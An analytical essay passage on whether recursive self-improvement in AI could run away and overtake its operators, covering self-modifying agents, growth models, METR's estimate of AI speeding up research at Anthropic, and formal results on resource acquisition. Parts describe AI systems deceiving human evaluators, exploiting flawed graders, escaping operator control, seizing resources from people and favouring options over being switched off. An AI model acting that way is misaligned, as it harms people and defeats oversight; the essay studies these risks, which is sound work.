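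The three conditions are hard to dispute, partly because the word "enough" is vague. Schaul's survey of the available kinds of feedback is more informative. Predicting the next word keeps a model tied to real text but doesn't measure what people want from it. Human ratings do measure that, but they come from outside the system. A second model trained to imitate the ratings can run inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit its mistakes. The agent can't correct those mistakes by learning, because its learning relies on the same feedback. Schaul concluded that no existing method of training language models had good enough feedback for a closed system.

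Zenil went further in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (January 2026), arguing that models trained increasingly on their own output must degenerate. A model that outputs heads and tails equally often shows how this could happen. Suppose the next model is trained to match a sample of 100 outputs, of which 53 are heads. It then produces 53% heads, and nothing pulls it back towards 50%. The percentage wanders from one generation to the next until it reaches 0 or 100, where it stays. Diversity, measured as the chance that two outputs differ, falls by 1% per generation on average, so half of it is gone after 69 generations. Perfect copying would prevent the decline but would only reproduce the same model.

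The original paper treated this decline as inevitable once the share of outside data approaches zero, but a revised version corrects the claim. In its simplest model, each generation replaces a fraction of the old model with outside data, which removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they approach zero, but so does the error. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Whether the error disappears therefore depends on the sum of the fractions across all generations, rather than on the latest fraction alone.

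Neither version shows that a learning loop must degenerate, because a learning loop has a `score` and pure imitation has none. Zenil accepts that a chess program can improve by playing only against itself, since the rules of chess determine who won. The loop risks degenerating when the model being trained also supplies the score, for example by grading its own essays. Zenil still objects that an intelligence explosion would require progress in many fields at once, and that the system would have to improve its own methods of evaluation. Something would then have to check those methods. A loop with a fixed target avoids this problem, but it can improve only what its designers knew how to measure.

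*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement was strongest where a formal checker could verify the results and weakest where a model assessed itself. Nearly all the papers studied improvement against a fixed outside standard. The survey also cites an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

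Even a sound outside test provides a limited amount of information. If 80 equally good versions of an agent each have an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the average version will solve 30, but the luckiest will typically solve about 39. A loop that keeps the top scorer will seem to have improved the agent from 50% to 65%, even though the agent is no better. *RRSI* (2026) describes this problem in agents that reuse the same tasks every round. Their apparent progress can come from noise or from tricks that work only on those tasks. Restricting which changes the agents proposed and which ones were kept led to better results on tasks that the loop had not used.

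### A part the loop can't change

Most AI agents consist of a language model and the software around it. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The surrounding software, often called a scaffold or harness, includes the model's instructions, tools, memory and working procedures. Rewriting this software takes far fewer resources than retraining the model, so many self-improving agents leave the weights unchanged.

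Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proved in September 2026 that the total gains of such an agent are bounded if its score has a maximum. The proof is one line long. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the agent starts at 0.2, its future gains can't total more than 0.8. If it improves every round, its gains must shrink towards zero. The same reasoning applies to any loop whose score has a maximum, whether or not the model is frozen.

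Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also assume, and acknowledge they have not proved, that each frozen model has its own ceiling, which no rewriting of the software can raise. Some ceiling must exist because the score has a maximum, but the result does not show how high it is. An agent that can write any program could in principle write one that trains a better model, then use that model as a tool. The ceiling would then have little to do with the original weights. The researchers acknowledge that new software may greatly extend what a frozen model can do before it reaches its limit, and they recommend that safety audits track changes to the software as well as to the model.

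In one study, an agent had four rounds to repair each of 55 real software faults. With the stronger of two models, the average gain in its best score was 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. These averages don't show why the gains shrank, because tasks already solved counted as zero and the unsolved ones were harder. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, the amount of code changed usually fell as the session went on. It fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so the decline could have a cause other than the AI model's fixed weights.

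There is better evidence that the model matters. *Dalek* (2026) recounts an experiment with STOP, a program that improves other programs and then works on itself, without changing the model's weights. Average performance rose over successive rounds when GPT-4 proposed the changes and fell when weaker models did. In a run reported by Meng and colleagues, training the model without changing the software raised a development score from 0.344 to 0.600. Running more copies of a model may not overcome its weaknesses, because the copies share them. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents built on models from one company, a majority failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

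### Successors that are worse than their parents

The five-line loop never replaces a version with one that scores worse, but an AI system that designs its own successor might. Harris (2026) models a population of such systems in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In the model, the systems design their successors, but people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. Harris calls this amount the system's fitness.

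In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise. If each system designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, the whole line declines towards zero, and people have nothing better to fund. High fitness today also doesn't guarantee success later, because a very fit system may design poor successors. The lineages that win in the long run are those with the fastest-growing product when the average fitness of each generation is multiplied together.

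Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every system must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which can only produce further copies. The locked copies prevent the population from losing a good design, much as the five-line loop does by keeping `current`. They eventually make up almost the whole population, so the process ends with systems that no longer design anything new. If fitness has no upper limit, useless systems can keep reappearing in large numbers even while average fitness reaches ever higher values.

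Deception can also raise fitness. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of a system's real usefulness and its success at deceiving human evaluators, and the two can evolve independently. Under the same two conditions, selection drives both to their maximum. Fitness could then keep rising after the systems stop becoming more useful. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people, but systems could still gain by exploiting flaws in the tests. The model is very simple, and its systems can't, for instance, communicate or adjust their designs to what people do.

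### Agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike the five-line loop, the Darwin Gödel Machine puts much of `change` inside `current`. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. A programming agent studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new agent then takes a programming test and joins an archive if it can still edit code. Any agent in the archive may become the parent of the next one, but agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be chosen.

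The main test was SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50%, while the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best attempt. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

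Two comparisons help explain the rise. When the original agent, instead of its improved descendants, made all the changes, gains tapered off quickly. This suggests that the descendants had become better at making improvements, which is self-improvement in the sense of premise 3. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each new agent built on the latest one, a bad change made all later progress harder. The archive also helped the search escape local optima. Twice in the ancestry of the best agent, a version scored worse than its parent but led to better ones later.

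Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits the system, and their results support this. When they switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet after the run, the best agent's score rose to 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were also fixed, and the researchers did not find out whether a longer run would have brought further improvement.

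An agent that gets better at programming is likely to get better at editing its own code, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers may not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the agent also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. Starting from agents that scored close to zero, the system reached 71% at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, compared with 63% for an existing hand-built reviewer. Part of the gain from near zero came from learning the required answer format, which the first agent had got wrong.

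The researchers then gave agents from these runs the unfamiliar job of building a grader for olympiad mathematics solutions. Over 50 rounds, the original agent made little or no progress, while the transferred agents improved their graders substantially. Nearly all the advantage came from the transferred improvement procedure, which had acquired features such as lasting memory and performance tracking. This is the clearest evidence so far that a loop can improve how it improves. But it supports a weaker claim than premise 3, because the researchers had deliberately let the agent edit the procedure. They also say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

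Newer agents have reached much higher scores. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several systems derived from the Darwin Gödel Machine, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well. The Mendel Gödel Machine, by Liu and colleagues, builds on it by comparing an agent's failures across tasks and different agents on the same task. With a frozen open-weight model, its score on Polyglot rose from 51% to 93% in about 40 hours, after only 24 self-modifications. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, it rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, a gain of six tasks. Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. On a harder benchmark, the Polyglot agent scored 26.7% without further changes, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel agent.

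A loop that scores 93% on Polyglot has little left to gain there, but its operators can choose a harder test or replace the model. The Mendel machine's starting agent scored higher on SWE-bench than the Darwin machine's final agent, mainly because it used a newer model, though the two were tested on different selections of tasks. A saturated loop may therefore start improving again when people change one of its fixed parts. The argument's choice between stopping and going on applies to a particular loop, but the companies that run such loops can keep starting new ones.

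A loop that changes both the software and the weights has one fewer fixed part. *RSI-Env* (2026) reports a run in which an agent rewrote its software and raised its score on factual questions from 82% to 85%. The improved agent then wrote 48 training examples, trained its model on them and reached 88%. Gains on one test sometimes came with losses elsewhere. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), most of the improvement usually came with the first new version. In the long stretch that followed, only two versions set new records, both after the AI had revised the software and then retrained the model to suit it.

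Some apparent self-improvement may simply be extra computation. *Dalek* cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that agents which rewrite their software do not consistently beat the much simpler method of letting the original agent use the same budget to compute for longer on each task. Even real self-improvement need not speed up. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a large gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one quicker, and that checking improvements may take increasing resources.

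*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested whether self-improvement accelerates, in what it calls an ignition test. The researchers put an agent that their loop had produced after 50 steps in charge of a new loop, and ran an otherwise identical loop with the original human-designed agent in charge. If gains are to accelerate, the new agent should find improvements faster than the original. It was not obviously worse, but with only three runs of 50 steps for each agent, the researchers could not tell whether it was better.

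## Whether continued improvement overtakes the operators

A learning loop can keep improving forever without overtaking its operators. Suppose its ability after *n* rounds is 100 − 50/*n*. This gives 50 after the first round, then 75, 83.3, 87.5 and so on. Its ability rises every round but never reaches 100, so operators with a constant ability of 100 always stay ahead.

Under premise 2, this loop counts as stopped because its gains become negligible. A loop that keeps making meaningful gains eventually passes every fixed level, but that may take a very long time. If a loop has no points after its first year and gains one point each time its total running time doubles, it reaches 10 points after about 1,000 years and 20 after about a million. The operators will probably improve in the meantime, so premise 6 depends on how fast each side improves.

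### A growth equation

A simple equation covers the main possibilities:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*ʳ

Here *A* is the loop's ability, treated as a single number, and *t* is time in years. The constant *c* sets the speed at the start, and the exponent *r* describes how growth depends on the ability already reached. Ability rises by the same amount every year if *r* is 0, and by the same percentage every year if *r* is 1. The percentage goes up over time if *r* is above 1 and down if *r* is below 1.

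If *A* starts at 1, the solution is *A* = (1 + (1 − *r*)*ct*)^(1/(1 − *r*)), except when *r* is exactly 1, where it is *A* = e^(*ct*). With *c* = 0.1, every version begins by growing at 10% a year, and they develop like this:

| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

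No real ability becomes infinite, so with *r* = 1.5, something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of energy, must slow the loop before year 20. The equation can't show how far the loop gets before that happens.

With *r* = 0.5 the loop also grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling, to 5% a year by year 20 and 1% by year 180. Suppose the operators start level with it and improve by a steady 5% a year. The loop's lead peaks at about 50% around year 20. The operators catch up after about 50 years and then keep pulling further ahead.

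Overtaking the loop eventually may not help the operators, though. If they improve by only 2% a year, the loop's lead grows to about fivefold by year 80 and lasts for more than 260 years. A contest for resources could be over well before the operators catch up. Premise 6 requires only that the loop be far enough ahead at some point, and a loop with *r* below 1 can get that far ahead of slow operators.

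When *r* is 1, the side with the higher percentage growth eventually gets ahead. When *r* is above 1, the loop overtakes operators who grow at any steady percentage, provided that *r* stays above 1 and the resources last. It is very hard to estimate *r* from a short record of growth. The three loops in the table, for example, are within 1% of each other after one year.

### The dispute over returns

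In September 1998 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a mailing list about what amounts to the value of *r*. Hanson, as quoted in Yudkowsky's *Re: AI big wins* (1998), imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better. As the AI improves, it tests and carries out ideas faster. But it tries the easiest and most promising ideas first, so it later has to test more ideas for each success, and each success takes more work.

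The growth equation can represent this. Suppose an AI that is twice as able can test ideas twice as fast. If it also has to test twice as many for each success, successes arrive at the same rate. Each success adds 10% to the AI's ability, so growth is exponential and *r* is 1. If it has to test only about 1.4 times as many, *r* is 1.5, and if it has to test about 2.8 times as many, *r* is 0.5. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should improve faster than its problems get harder, since this had not happened in areas such as computer hardware.

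Yudkowsky accepted the argument for an AI that only makes its existing design more efficient. He expected an AI at each level of intelligence to produce a burst of ideas and then plateau, as Eurisko had. He thought further progress depended on whether the burst carried the AI to a better basic design. He compared the AI to somebody climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. A climber who can't reach the next rung after a few tries will probably stay stuck until a person helps. Otherwise the climber goes all the way to the top.

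If Yudkowsky was right, *r* is not constant but stays high while the rungs are within reach and collapses at the first gap. The analogy gives no reason to expect the rungs to be close together. He was also thinking of an AI as a single mind with one level of ability. He thought human science advances steadily because it mixes many ordinary researchers with a few geniuses, so obstacles are eventually overcome and breakthroughs don't keep compounding. AI companies now combine large human staffs with many copies of several models, and the staff can help a stuck system over a gap. In this respect, their progress should look more like that of human science than that of a single mind.

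Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the speed of improvement as the effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve further. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, that effort grows with its ability, so *r* would be about 1 if recalcitrance stayed constant.

One of Bostrom's models predicts much more dramatic growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that in this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The model assumes that the AI and its human developers contribute equally at the start, and that recalcitrance halves every time the AI's intelligence doubles. The figures depend almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stayed constant, an AI that started improving at the same speed would be only three times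 as intelligent after 18 months as it was at the start.

Thorstad criticizes the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that its supporters have to show that accelerating growth will last, and that past acceleration is poor evidence of this. For example, world population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion.

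His other main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. The power of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put vastly more people and money into chip research as its productivity fell eighteenfold.

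The chip figures leave room for a learning loop to keep up its pace of improvement. Those 43 years contained about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. If every doubling of chip power had itself raised the amount of research by more than 15%, for example by letting the same engineers do more, the doublings could have kept their pace without any extra people. Harder ideas therefore put *r* below 1 only if research capacity grows too slowly to compensate. AI systems now do a good deal of research on their own, while chips did little in those years.

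### Gain, hardness and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the two effects in one number, which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, by how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. The number is

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

The gain, *a*, is how strongly an increase in ability would raise the productivity of later research without any losses. The closure, *χ*, is the fraction of this gain that remains after testing, training and the other steps between an idea and a better AI system. The hardness, *σ*, is how quickly further progress gets harder as ability rises. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development if *R* is above 1, and its effects die away if *R* is below 1.

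For example, suppose a 1% rise in ability would raise research productivity by 0.6%, but slow reviews and failed experiments eliminate half of that gain. Suppose the same rise also makes further progress 0.2% harder. Then *R* is 0.5 × 0.6/0.2, or 1.5. When feedback is immediate and these quantities stay constant, the model reduces to the growth equation above, with *r* = 1 + *χa* − *σ*. In the example *r* is 1.1, and in general *R* is above 1 exactly when *r* is.

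In Burtsev's basic model, *R* does not depend on money, computers or staff. A company that doubles its research budget will progress faster, but in the model each improvement still leads to the same amount of further improvement. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that *R* is above 1, and if *R* is only just above 1, the resulting progress may at first be hard to tell from ordinary progress.

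Feedback also takes time, because an improvement has to reach a new model before it can help with research. If this takes six months and *R* is 1.5, a small improvement can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year, however many computers the company buys. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise *R*.

Burtsev's main scenarios assume that current methods have some upper limit, and that hardness rises steeply as the loop approaches it. *R* must then eventually fall below 1, though a scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another burst. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, halfway to the limit, and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. With a six-month delay, the results are:

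| Gain, *a* | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the gains to show different kinds of behaviour, because nobody has measured gain, closure or hardness directly. But the table does show that a loop can speed up progress considerably without running away, so it could still overtake operators who improve slowly. With a gain of 0.5, *R* never reaches 1, but superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than with no feedback. With a gain of 3, *R* is slightly above 1 for a while and drops back well before AGI, yet the step from AGI to superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to 12.

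Several companies can also form a loop together, with an *R* above 1 across the industry even if each operator keeps its own below 1. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other, which copies or buys the result. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but across the two, each unit leads to 1.1 more. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that share a lot get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though the sharing laboratories put in 20% less effort.

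### How much AI speeds up AI research

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published the most detailed outside study so far of this feedback in a working company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was an index combining many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

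METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no shortage of computing power or data holding progress back.

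Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR said the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

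Outside access still made a difference. Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

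Estimating *r* requires knowing whether progress is still accelerating. If a steady rise in the index means steady percentage growth in ability, a one-time switch to a faster steady rise is compatible with *r* = 1 and a larger *c*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could support an even weaker reading, in which scores jumped once with the Mythos model and then kept rising at the old rate. Unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a steady rise 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. A year of data from one company isn't enough to tell a faster steady rise from one that keeps getting faster.

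Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the speed of progress takes far more than twice as much research labour. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to provide half the growth and only the algorithms have sped up, they must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, it must have increased ninefold. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

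Needing ten times the labour for only a doubling suggests that the gain in Burtsev's sense is modest. But AI seems to have provided most of that labour within about a year, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. If models keep improving, the next tenfold increase in labour may also come quickly.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI does, and is meant to help outsiders follow a process they can't see. Its main figure is that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July work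 records and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means it did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic used Claude models to grade Claude's work, so the graders may share its blind spots.

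If the 26% took no time, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, and research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research also requires AI to speed up much of the work that people still lead. That work includes choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on such choices at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is rapid progress, but it doesn't show that Claude makes better choices than researchers do.

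### Reasons to doubt a runaway

The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast but doubts that it will run away. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Burtsev's terms, that would put *R* somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. Naam acknowledged that better data might change the estimate and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

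METR's result is compatible with Naam's. For years, AI companies have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power and research labour, and that growth sustained progress while ideas got harder to find. AI assistance can double the pace while those resources are growing, even if it could not sustain progress by itself. A company could test this by no longer adding computers and checking whether progress still accelerates, but no leading company has tried.

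A second essay by Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares the length of tasks that AI can complete in tests with its performance on messy, real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from tests were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. A constant gap would only mean that real work lags behind tests. If the hardest parts of AI research are like this messy work, METR's index overstates how much the loop helps with them.

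A runaway requires that models can keep building their successors, that each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and that friction doesn't build up along the way. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects friction in turning an idea into a finished model to undermine all three conditions. An agent can improve one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Most of the difficulty lies in gaining the last one to three per cent without damaging other abilities. Adding agents and computers then brings more repetition and waste. In Burtsev's model this would mean a low closure, possibly one that falls as the company adds agents.

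In March, Lambert predicted that progress would look more linear than exponential in retrospect. So far, METR's estimate counts against that prediction, but only for well-specified tasks, where he expected AI to be most useful.

In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The feedback has three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he did before. On the second, he argues that a doubling without faster growth in computing power rules out the most pessimistic views, in which a shortage of computers for experiments would have cancelled the benefit of extra labour. The shortage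 could still appear later. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", but expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without one.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect an AI that companies would prefer to their entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. Such a large miss is a reason to take fast growth seriously, but also to avoid relying heavily on the revised forecast, which extends recent trends from a short record.

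### Operators who use the same AI

At present the loop and its operators work together, though Premise 6 treats them as separate competitors. Burtsev counts human researchers as part of the loop, and the speed-up METR measured came from people and AI combined. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Evidence that this joint system is accelerating therefore doesn't yet show that an AI is outpacing its operators.

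A rough calculation shows what separation would require. Let *H* be what the operators can do without AI, *A* what the AI can do, and *s* the share of the AI's ability that they can reliably direct to their own ends. The operators then have *H* + *sA* on their side, and (1 − *s*)*A* is left to work against them. The AI is ahead when

(1 − 2*s*)*A* > *H*

If the operators can direct none of the AI's ability, the AI overtakes them as soon as *A* exceeds *H*. If they can direct 40% of it, the AI overtakes them only when *A* exceeds 5*H*. If they can direct half or more, it never overtakes them, however fast it grows. Abilities do not add up this simply, and attacking may be easier than defending. But on this account a high *r* is not enough for premise 6, which also requires the operators to lose the use of a large part of the AI's ability, or never to have had it.

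Whether *s* falls as the AI improves depends partly on whether the operators can still check its work. They already need AI to do this. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for closer inspection, and that about 50 of the most serious go to a human reviewer. Such tools let a small staff supervise far more work than it could read, if the monitoring models are reliable.

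Human review also slows the loop. In Burtsev's model, it can become a bottleneck that lowers closure, so a company that reviews less may get better models sooner. But it would know less about what those models do, and might be able to direct a smaller share of their ability. Competition rewards the speed immediately, while the weaker control may not become apparent until the AI is much more capable.

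## Whether a fixed target gives a loop reason to take resources

A loop can get "enough" resources from its operators or by taking them without permission. The chess loop described earlier could run on a laptop or fill a data centre, but either way it would have only what somebody chose to pay for. It would cost its operators money without competing with them for resources, since they could spend next month's money on something else. Premise 4 requires a loop that takes more than its operators granted.

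Giving a loop more resources can make it more or less likely to take others. With more computing power it tries more candidates, so it is more likely to find one that takes resources, but it may also have less use for them. A program that has to sort a million records by noon would gain from borrowing a second computer only if its own is too slow to finish in time. The argument therefore works only for a loop that has enough resources to take more and still has a use for more.

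### Taking from places the target ignores

In their formal model of resource acquisition, Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions. At every step, an agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions need resources, some use them up, and some produce more. The agent gives each region's final state a value and follows the plan with the highest total.

Suppose the agent places no value on what happens in one region and can extract resources there without a lasting net loss, as with solar panels, which eventually produce as much energy as it took to make them. Then at least one of the agent's best plans takes those resources. Plans that leave the region alone may be just as good, because the agent may have no use for the resources. But if the resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could with none from outside, every best plan takes something from the region.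 The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to switch a bit between 0 and 1. It wants 1s. Suppose it starts with no energy, and its own region holds three 0s, each worth one point if it becomes a 1. A second region, where people live, holds three 1s, each worth *w* points to the agent. If it leaves the people alone, it can burn one of its own bits to switch another, which earns one point. Burning bits in the second region changes its total as follows:

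| Bits burned where people live | Total score | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.8 | *w* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 3*w* | 1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 2 + 2*w* | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 2 + *w* | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that places no value on the second region burns all of it. The agent with *w* = 0.4 does the same, although it would keep those bits if it had another source of energy. With *w* = 0.8 it burns one bit, and with *w* = 1.2 it burns none. Even then, the people are safe only because their bits are already 1s. If one were a 0 and they wanted it to stay that way, the agent would burn one of its own leftover bits to switch it to 1.

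The result also depends on how much energy the agent starts with and how much it can use. If it starts with three units, it can switch all its own bits at once, so it gains nothing by burning the second region. In the general version, an indifferent agent is certain to burn nearly everything in a region only if there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on.

In the model, a rich supply of energy in space would not protect the Earth unless stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded. This counts against Tipler's view, mentioned earlier, that resources are too plentiful for machines to bother with ours. Similarly, a company with one huge oil field will still drill a small one if the oil is worth more than the drilling. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that stripping the Earth would use more than it yielded. A square metre of land receives something like 10 million joules of sunlight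 a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly 100 million more. The model gives slightly more support to Hall and Waser's hope for trade, because its agent does trade with people, but only while trade brings in more than force would.

This analysis concerns the best possible plan, found by an agent that can predict the results of everything it might do, including how people would respond. A learning loop can't predict all this. If resources are useful and the loop's candidates can reach them, the theorems show where the highest scores lie, but not that the loop will get there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can't be used to predict when an algorithm with limited computing power would start to behave this way.

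### Counting goals

The bit universe assumes a particular goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what an agent would do if its goal were unspecified. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The agent's action determines the probability of reaching each next state, and a reward function assigns a number to every state.

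Suppose a robot in a hallway can either switch itself off for good or walk to a junction, then enter room A, B or C and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes, one to each. A robot that maximizes its average reward over an endless future will choose the outcome worth 4. That outcome is being switched off in six of the 24 assignments and entering one of the rooms in the other 18, so walking to the junction is best in three-quarters of them.

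The particular numbers don't matter. If a reward function makes switching off best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for room A makes room A best. This swap turns each reward function that favours switching off into a different one that favours walking on, so those that favour switching off can never outnumber those that favour walking on. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of rearranging them favour the choice that leads to more options as favour the other choice.

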